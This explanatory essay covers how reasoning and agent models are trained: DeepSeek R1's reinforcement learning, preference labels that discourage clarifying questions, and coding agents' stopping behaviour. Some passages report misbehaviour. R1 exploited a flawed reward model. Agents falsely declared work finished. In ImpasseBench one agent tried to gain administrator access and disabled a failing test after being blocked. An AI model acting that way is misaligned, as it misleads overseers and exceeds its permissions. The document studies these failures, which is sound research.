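Before R1, human reasoning data consisted mostly of worked solutions, in which a person writes down the steps from a question to its answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the usual method, in which human experts write a small set of these solutions and the model learns to imitate them before any reinforcement learning. The solutions tend to be short. In one school problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the student has to find the total. A worked solution needs two lines, and a writer who misread the question at first would fix the mistake before handing it in.

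OpenAI tried buying judgements of reasoning instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A typical step was "So the denominator is 3x-7." The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 11 per solution. The researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since labels on obvious errors would have improved it little.

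The labels were used to train a reward model to estimate whether each step was correct. The reward model then picked the best of many attempts at a problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. However, the labels stopped at the first wrong step, partly to limit the cost, so PRM800K contains many examples of reasoning going wrong but no labels on what to do next.

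### Sixteen attempts at each question

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning. A fixed prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but gave no advice on how to reason. Each training step then went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program scored every attempt. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and computer code had to pass a set of tests. The program also rewarded the required layout.
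3. The program compared each attempt with the others at the same question, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward.
4. Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Ignoring the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 right, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on questions that the model already gets right occasionally. It also scores only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer after two false starts gets the same reward as one with no false starts.

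Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000 for rented processors, not counting pretraining. At the $86 an hour that Mercor claims to pay on average, the same money would buy roughly 2,350 hours of expert work.

People had written the exam questions, the reference answers and the programming problems, but not the reasoning between question and answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version, lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest questions and tens of thousands of science and logic questions among the training data for reasoning.

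### Longer answers and second thoughts

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. (The original report in January 2025 gave 71.0% for single attempts, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).)

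Responses grew longer throughout training, until the model was using hundreds to thousands of tokens on a problem. DeepSeek did not reward length itself. Training presumably favoured longer attempts because they reached the right answer more often. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens to make room for longer responses, and both length and accuracy jumped.

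The model also began to go back over its own work. In DeepSeek's best-known example, it stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts again from the original equation. To measure this more broadly, the researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. Longer answers contain more of most words, so part of that rise may only reflect length. The change in the use of "wait" is more suggestive, since the word hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. But the limit on length doubled at about the same point, so longer answers may also explain some of this change.

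### Why R1 used examples after all

DeepSeek gave several reasons for not training R1-Zero on human-written reasoning examples. They are expensive to collect in large numbers and carry human biases. A model that imitates them may also never outperform the people who wrote them or find methods that people would not think of. The Nature version adds that human answers often leave out reflection and verification. This last reason seems the strongest, since the reasoning traces that contractors write often leave out these steps too.

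But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek wanted a product and believed that users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud, so for R1 it collected a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero made several attempts at each of thousands of questions, and a filter kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. The annotators edited long reasoning that a model had produced, which takes much less time than writing it from scratch.

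DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on these examples, then put it through reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the cold-start examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
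| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek attributed the lower mathematics scores in the middle column to the small number of examples. But the score of 59.0 is nearly four times the base model's 15.6 on the same competition, so a few thousand long examples can evidently teach a model a great deal, if a developer has them. Here they came from R1-Zero, after millions of attempts.

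The second round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 more reasoning examples, which the model generated and DeepSeek filtered for correctness. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,000 tokens. Nearly all were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might make R1 weaker in longer conversations.

The curation makes R1 poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, note that R1's humanlike habits may come from the chosen examples. DeepSeek agrees and adds that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

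Some of R1's reasoning habits are not very humanlike. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 usually breaks a problem down, reaches a provisional answer, then reconsiders it again and again. They call this repetition "rumination". Accuracy on a problem tends to fall once the reasoning passes a certain length. On one problem, R1 had to seat eight people around a table with three of them together. It found the correct answer, 720, early on. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, returned to the same idea many rounds later, and eventually got 480. A person who had found 720 would probably check it once or twice and stop. R1 may have kept going partly because the reward for correct answers did not penalize longer reasoning.

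### Creating reasoning or bringing it out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates this kind of reasoning or only makes the model use what it learned in pretraining. DeepSeek's own account is compatible with the second view. R1-Zero had no annotator's reasoning to imitate during reinforcement learning, but the company says its base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces, because the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

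*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for "bringing out". It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem once in 50 tries on average, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training that raises the success rate to 60% per try would greatly improve the usual score but hardly change pass@256.

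Yue and colleagues compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more on every benchmark when given enough attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that training had made the base models' good reasoning more frequent but had added no new reasoning, and had made the models lose some rare solutions.

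*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that pass@256 can fall despite real gains, because losses from training too long outweigh them. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for training on checkable answers. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data, while others that had been solvable could no longer be solved.

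But 256 failed attempts don't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and a second batch of 256 might then succeed without any training. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about one billion parameters through training on school mathematics. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 tries, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also tested how well the model's internal activity distinguished sound steps from planted mistakes, and found no clear improvement. They take these results as support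 for "bringing out". But coverage grew, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it shrink, and such small gains are weak evidence about R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose fivefold. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened internal features the base model already had, but that 13 features seemed to emerge during training.

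Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on small steps it can already do lets it assemble long solutions it could not produce before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises each step to 90%, the whole attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it almost never completed the whole solution. This is close to the earlier argument that a thousand days of thought might consist of the same steps as ten minutes of thought.

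The dispute matters most to data buyers where pretraining text is thin. Mathematics, code and explanations of both are plentiful online, but there are few records of an analyst discarding three weeks of work. If reinforcement learning only brings out what is already in the model, it will struggle to produce the judgement behind such a decision, and long demonstrations will keep their value. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's reasoning, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new reasoning patterns.

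### Work that a program cannot mark

Even the more optimistic view requires a reliable way to score the result. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. For helpfulness it had to use a reward model, which it applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. When the reward model was used for more steps, R1 learned to exploit its flaws, and the reward score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek went back to human annotation.

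Much professional work is harder to mark than a proof. A memo on whether a mining company should move into data centres has no reference answer. Two experienced advisers might disagree, and the company may need years to find out who was right. Lightman and colleagues had already expected that answers would not be easy to check in more complex fields. An expert's rubric can replace the answer key, but a model that marks with the rubric can make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit.

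The reasoning in a memo also matters for its own sake. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers does not ensure that the written reasoning led to the answer, or that someone else could follow it to the same conclusion. That is tolerable when an answer key exists, but a memo's reader has only the reasoning to judge the conclusion by.

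Some work can be checked, but only slowly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in one benchmark of real software problems, only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which solved 42.0%. Developers have since extended the method to long agent tasks, but a job that takes hours to attempt and test still yields far fewer scored attempts than a competition problem.

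## Preference labels on single replies and the missing clarifying question

DeepSeek's warning about single exchanges also applies to preference labels. Labellers usually judge a reply without seeing what the user writes next, as they did for InstructGPT. Several researchers suspect that this teaches models to answer a vague request at once when they should ask what the user means. Some evidence supports this, but the main experiments test it only indirectly.

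### A question about football

In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi asked several chatbots who the highest-paid football player was (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). GPT-4 assumed the question was about soccer and named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, with their clubs and salaries, in about 100 words. Google's Gemini assumed American football and named the quarterback Joe Burrow. Neither asked which sport the user meant.

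Suppose ten labellers compare GPT-4's answer with the reply "Do you mean soccer or American football?", and six of them have soccer in mind. Those six see a complete answer beside a reply that contains no information, so they will probably choose the answer. The other four may prefer the question, but if the developer goes by majority vote, training will make similar answers more likely. If each labeller could instead reply to the question and read the model's next message, all ten could get the player they wanted, while the direct answer would still satisfy only six.

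Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored a similar pair of replies. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a complete function that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asked about the user's preferences. A judge model rated the complete function as more helpful. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the score also covered the next two or three turns of conversation.

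### Human experts and GPT-3.5 in the same conversations

The best-known early measurement of the missing questions comes from Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. Linguists call the understanding that two speakers share "common ground", and the study counted three ways of building it, which it calls grounding acts:

- **Clarification** checks what the other person meant. When a student learning English described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl.
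- **A follow-up** asks for something further. When someone wrote that friends were upset about their leaving for a new job, the supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?"
- **Acknowledgement** signals understanding, as in "I see". The researchers counted only messages that did nothing else.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the message instead. GPT-4 then classified the human and model messages. Because GPT-3.5 always continued from the human conversation, its earlier mistakes could not build up.

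The table gives the share of messages that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Conversations | Clarifications | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% / 0% | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% |
| English lessons | 3.8% / 0.6% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% |
| Charity appeals | 0.3% / 0% | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |

Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5%, while the nine shortfalls in the table average about 73%. The shortfalls vary a lot. In English lessons, for example, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. People rarely asked for clarification either (in fewer than 4% of their messages), so most of the gap is in follow-ups and acknowledgements.

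GPT-3.5 also used these acts at different moments from the human experts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 100 when it is complete. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and close to 0 for clarifications. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who continued the same 50 support conversations scored between 29 and 48. Because even professionals often disagree about when to ask, it is hard to count a missing question as an error in any single message.

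### What preference training changed

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B and tested it on the emotional support chats. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then applied DPO, the preference method that the LongWriter researchers also used. The preference labels were model-generated and came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preference labels, using either DPO or the reinforcement-learning method PPO.

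| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama after SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

According to the abstract, training on preference data reduced grounding acts. Follow-ups fell by a fifth to a quarter in all three comparisons, but Mistral produced more acknowledgements after preference training, enough to raise the combined rate of the three acts from 32.6% to 36.0% of messages. Clarification rates hardly changed in absolute terms. Mistral's nearly doubled, but from such a low level that the difference is within the margin of error, while Llama's rose slightly under PPO and fell slightly under DPO. Agreement with people fell more consistently. Preference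 training lowered kappa for every act in both models, and Mistral's agreement tended to worsen with longer training.

The experiment therefore supports the idea that preference training discourages follow-up questions and makes models worse at choosing when to ask. It is weak evidence that such training removed clarifying questions, because the models asked so few to begin with.

UltraFeedback's labels give a more direct hint: 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Questions may have been more common in responses that were worse for other reasons. Time pressure on human labellers can't explain the difference, because a model made the judgements.

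### Labelling after the next turn

Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" that single-turn labels cause models to guess, but they tried a remedy based on that idea. In their double-turn labels, a labeller answers the model's clarifying question, reads its next message, and only then judges which first reply was better.

They tested this with simulated users and short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had already supplied answers to these questions, and their answers sometimes differed because they had understood the question differently. The researchers treated each distinct answer as the one that a particular user wanted. For a question with k users, labelling went as follows:

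1. One model produced six possible clarifying questions, and another gave one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a third model played each user in turn and replied with that user's meaning in mind.
3. A fourth model, trained to answer after a clarification, used the reply to give a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scored m/k, where m is the number of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer was scored the same way, and it won any tie, to discourage needless questions.

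When two users mean different kinds of football, a direct answer can score at most 1/2, while a good clarifying question can score 1.

The researchers trained three small base models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers that the model gave.

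| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, before preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

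Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by about 5 points in the second and third rows. However, both of those models always ask a clarifying question, so the comparison covers which question to ask but not whether to ask one. The single-turn labels also came from an existing reward model trained on AI feedback, so the comparison does not involve human labellers.

Among the models that can choose whether to ask, training on double-turn labels raised the share of test questions on which the model asked for clarification from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. This shows that labels that take the next turn into account can teach a model to ask more. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a version of these models on single-turn labels, so they did not test whether such labels would have taught them to ask less.

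The paper reports a gain of about 3% over existing methods in judging when to ask a clarifying question, but the detailed results are mixed. The Llama 2 model was better than the alternatives at recognising when it could safely answer directly, scoring 61.9% against 60.1% for the next best. It was only slightly better than chance at matching people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous, scoring 53.7% against 52.1% for chance, while a separate classifier scored 59.0%.

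The simulated users may also have made asking look more useful than it is. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions. In the tests, GPT-4 played the user and knew the answer the user wanted. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. A real person who wants to know the highest-paid player can say which sport they mean, but they can't hint at a name they don't know.

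### Looking several turns ahead

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B and scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, with GPT-4o mini as the user. The score for a whole conversation was

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity,

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and a judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average of this score over several simulated continuations, each up to w turns long.

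Setting w to 0 gives an ordinary single-turn reward. The researchers compared this with w = 1, 2 and 3 on a task in which the model helps someone write an article. Looking ahead improved the finished article, shortened the conversation and raised the interactivity rating, and larger values of w generally did better. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of scoring only one turn, because the model, the task and the components of the score stayed the same. But it tested only automatic rewards, and human labellers might rate a clarifying question higher than a judge model does.

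The headline result was an 18.5% relative gain in task performance over the same Llama model prompted to ask questions. In absolute terms, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11% to 13%.

The researchers also took a version trained only on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 28% of the unambiguous ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Training had made the model ask much more often, but had only partly improved how well it distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. On a measure that balances the two kinds of error, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, 56.6 to 55.1.

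A study with 201 real participants provides better evidence for asking clarifying questions. Each participant spent about half an hour writing a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the ordinary Llama model, and finished 10.4% sooner. One participant complained that the ordinary model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Those who used the model with a prompt to ask questions took longer than either group, and one said it kept asking the same ones. One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

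### The cost of a wrong guess

A wrong guess can do harm because the user's attempt to correct it often fails, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will calculate three hours instead of the correct five.

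The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

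Each model attempted each instruction ten times, so the researchers could separate ability from luck. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the early part of the conversation went.

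In four of the tasks, the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so an early wrong guess alone did not lower the score. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop partly to models filling in missing details with assumptions, then relying too much on their earlier answers when the real details arrived. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn helped only a little, raising GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 with the full instruction.

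Translation was an exception. Two models translated a German document about as well two sentences at a time as they did when given the whole document. Each new pair of sentences doesn't require changes to the earlier translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Models therefore seem to have trouble revising earlier work, which short examples also rarely show.

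This experiment measures the models' behaviour but does not test what caused it. The models were from 2025 or earlier. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what the user intended, and did not lack ability. They report that their method significantly reduced the drop across a range of models.

Suppose the model's guess has a probability p of being right, and a wrong guess is c times as bad for the user as a clarifying question. On average, guessing is then (1 − p) × c times as bad as asking, so asking is better when that number is greater than 1. If six users in ten mean soccer, the model should ask only when a wrong guess is more than 2.5 times as bad as a question. A user who can fix the mistake by typing "I meant the NFL" would be better off with the guess. But if a coding agent works for an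 hour on a wrong assumption, and a question would have taken a minute, c is about 60, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. The findings of Laban and colleagues suggest that c can be high in ordinary conversation too, because models recover so badly from wrong guesses.

### Other reasons to answer at once

The same calculation suggests a rival to the labelling explanation, which is that labellers may prefer direct answers because users do too. Most people with a quick factual question might rather get a likely answer than a question back, and a label that records this preference is accurate. The participants in the CollabLLM study liked being questioned, but they had half an hour of writing to do and only a rough idea of what they wanted. A model can also avoid choosing between answering and asking by giving an answer for each kind of football. Zhang and colleagues mention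 such replies, but their models could only give one answer or ask a question.

Tests in which nobody can answer a model's questions could have the same effect as single-turn labels. In most benchmarks, the instruction is complete and the model gets one reply, so asking a question earns no credit. The same is true of reinforcement learning with answer keys. If R1-Zero had answered a mathematics problem with a clarifying question, it would have scored 0, as it would for any other wrong answer. The reasoning models R1 and OpenAI's o3 got lost in conversation about as badly as the other models tested. That is compatible with this explanation, but models without this kind of training got lost too.

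Instructions also affect whether a model asks questions. Shaikh and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions but not to overdo it. The share of its support messages with follow-ups rose from 11% to 42%, compared with a human rate of 28%. Its agreement with people on when to use follow-ups rose from 12 to 26, but its clarifying questions matched the human ones no better than chance. A model may therefore fail to ask partly because it hasn't been told to, but telling it to ask changes how often it asks more easily than it improves its timing.

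These explanations are compatible, and a commercial model has usually been exposed to all of these influences. There is reasonably good evidence that rewards that take later turns into account make models ask more clarifying questions. It is much less clear how much of their original reluctance to ask came from single-turn labels.

### How often a deployed agent asks

Developers can evidently change this behaviour. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use AI agents. During complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports that, for the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification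 in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

Many of these stops were not clarifying questions in the sense of the football example. According to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, Claude's most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), gather diagnostic information (21%) and clarify a vague request (13%). If the same mix applies to the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns on those goals. These figures don't measure how often Claude should have asked but did not, and coding agents sometimes fail to seek help even when they are blocked.

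According to Darwin AI, Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when it is uncertain. The report does not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether people judged whole conversations or Anthropic used another method.

### One turn and a few minutes

Paying for longer labelling tasks would not fix the missing clarifying question unless those tasks included the user's next message. A labeller could spend an hour checking every salary in GPT-4's answer and still never learn that the user meant American football. With a double-turn label, the same person would answer the clarifying question by typing "the NFL", read one more line and finish in perhaps a minute.

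None of these experiments varied how long labellers worked, and in several of them a model produced the labels or rewards. Labellers with more time might notice that a request is ambiguous and give more credit to a clarifying question, even without seeing the next turn. A developer could test this by giving some labellers two minutes and others twenty, and showing the next turn to half of each group. Training a copy of the same model on each of the four sets of labels would separate the effect of time from the effect of seeing the next turn.

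## Coding agents that stop too early and too late

The LongWriter experiments showed that a model can learn from its training examples where an answer normally ends. A coding agent, which is a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, must similarly decide after every step whether to continue or declare the job finished. If its training tasks were mostly short, it may have learned to declare tasks finished before their requirements are met. This premature completion would then be a direct result of buying short examples.

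If agents learned a typical stopping point from short tasks, they would be expected to stop early on long tasks and at about the right time on short ones. Some do stop early on long tasks, but several also overrun on short ones. Two of these typically take more steps after solving a task than they needed to solve it.

### Building a library from a description

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives an agent an empty folder and a written specification of about 18,800 tokens, and asks it to build a complete Python library. The agent works alone, with no limit on turns (exchanges between the agent and its software environment). The 104 tasks come from open-source libraries, and the researchers scored each attempt with the original library's tests, which the agent could not see. The best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average, and no agent fully reproduced more than five libraries.

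The researchers counted a run as an early termination if the agent declared the job finished in fewer than 100 turns. They separately counted runs in which the agent never declared the job finished, either because it stopped to wait for a user or because it ran out of time.

| Model | Average turns | Declared finished in under 100 turns | Never declared finished | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
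| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 70 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 181 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

GPT-5 tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether to proceed. This differs from premature completion because GPT-5 did not claim to have finished, and a user could have told it to continue. Training on conversations might encourage this behavior, because someone usually replies in a conversation. Evidently, models that rarely ask clarifying questions in a chat can still stop to ask permission when no user is there to reply.

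The 100-turn limit is a crude measure of stopping too soon. A quarter of the libraries have 1,500 lines of code or fewer, and a quick agent might build one of those properly in 90 turns. The limit also misses false claims of completion made after turn 100. Claude Sonnet 4 declared about 102 of the 104 libraries finished, but only five passed every test, so at least 97 of those declarations were wrong by the strictest standard. The Qwen model declared at most 56 libraries finished, so Claude made more false declarations even though its libraries were much more complete. A yes-or-no definition of premature completion treats failing one hidden test the same as leaving out half the library.

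Work after the first 100 turns can still be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose steadily as the researchers raised its turn limit from 50 to 200, then levelled off. But Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, more than any other model, and passed only 22.7% of the tests. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Working on after the fix

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies premature termination and continuing after the task is done as separate agent errors. A benchmark that scores only the final result can easily miss the second, because an agent that fixes a bug at step 10 and stops at step 50 gets the same score as one that stops at step 10.

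Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long agents keep running after they first produce a correct patch (a set of changes to the code). They used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue, such as a bug report, in an existing project. They saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version, without showing the agent the results. If the first correct patch appears at step F and the run ends at step S, the termination lag is S − F, and its share of the run is (S − F)/S.

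The table gives medians on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks.

| Model | Step of first correct patch | Steps after it | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

On a second set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the shares were 37% for Qwen3-Coder and 54% for Laguna. The 35–60% range therefore covers both small open models and recent commercial ones.

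Much of this extra work is reasonable. The agent can't see the official tests, so it has to check for itself that the patch works, and a careful programmer would also run some tests before submitting. Running tests, writing new ones or building the project made up 48–63% of the later steps, and reading files and reviewing changes made up another 15–29%. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

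Cim and colleagues could measure the lag only in runs that reached a correct patch. Some of the other runs may have stopped too soon, so the same agent could stop too late on some tasks and too early on others. This could happen if the agent had learned to work for a typical length of, say, about 70 steps, which would be far too long for a fix that takes 9 and far too short for a library that takes 180. The two studies used different models, so they cannot show whether any single agent behaves this way.

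### When the agent cannot succeed

Blocked tasks are a better test of whether agents stop after a typical number of steps. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench by taking 102 solvable repair tasks and interfering with the software environment in one of twelve ways. Some faults cleared after a retry, but six required outside help. In one of these, the system administrator owned the source files and the agent had no permission to change them. Each run could last up to 80 steps. The benchmark marks the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs help.

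The researchers ran eight models and collected 19,371 trajectories. When a task needed outside help, the agents nearly always had enough evidence to know this, on average after seven or eight steps. They then made an average of 38.9 further tool calls, and about a third of the runs used up all 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen by step 5 that it could not edit the source files. It kept trying, attempted to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

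When nothing was wrong or the fault was recoverable, 98.5% of runs ended within the 80 steps. The same models ran much longer on blocked tasks, where they could not succeed. The state of the work must have influenced when they stopped, because agents that had only learned to stop after a typical number of steps would have stopped on the blocked tasks too.

Kimi K2.5 reached the limit on these faults in most of its runs, while two Qwen3-Coder models reached it in fewer than 1% of runs and neither version of GPT-5.6 ever did. The agents could have ended a run honestly, because the submission tool let them mark their work as unverified.

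Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after sufficient evidence from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point, such as guessing an administrator password or weakening a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. But the tool also led the agent to give up on a fault that would have cleared after another try in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra.

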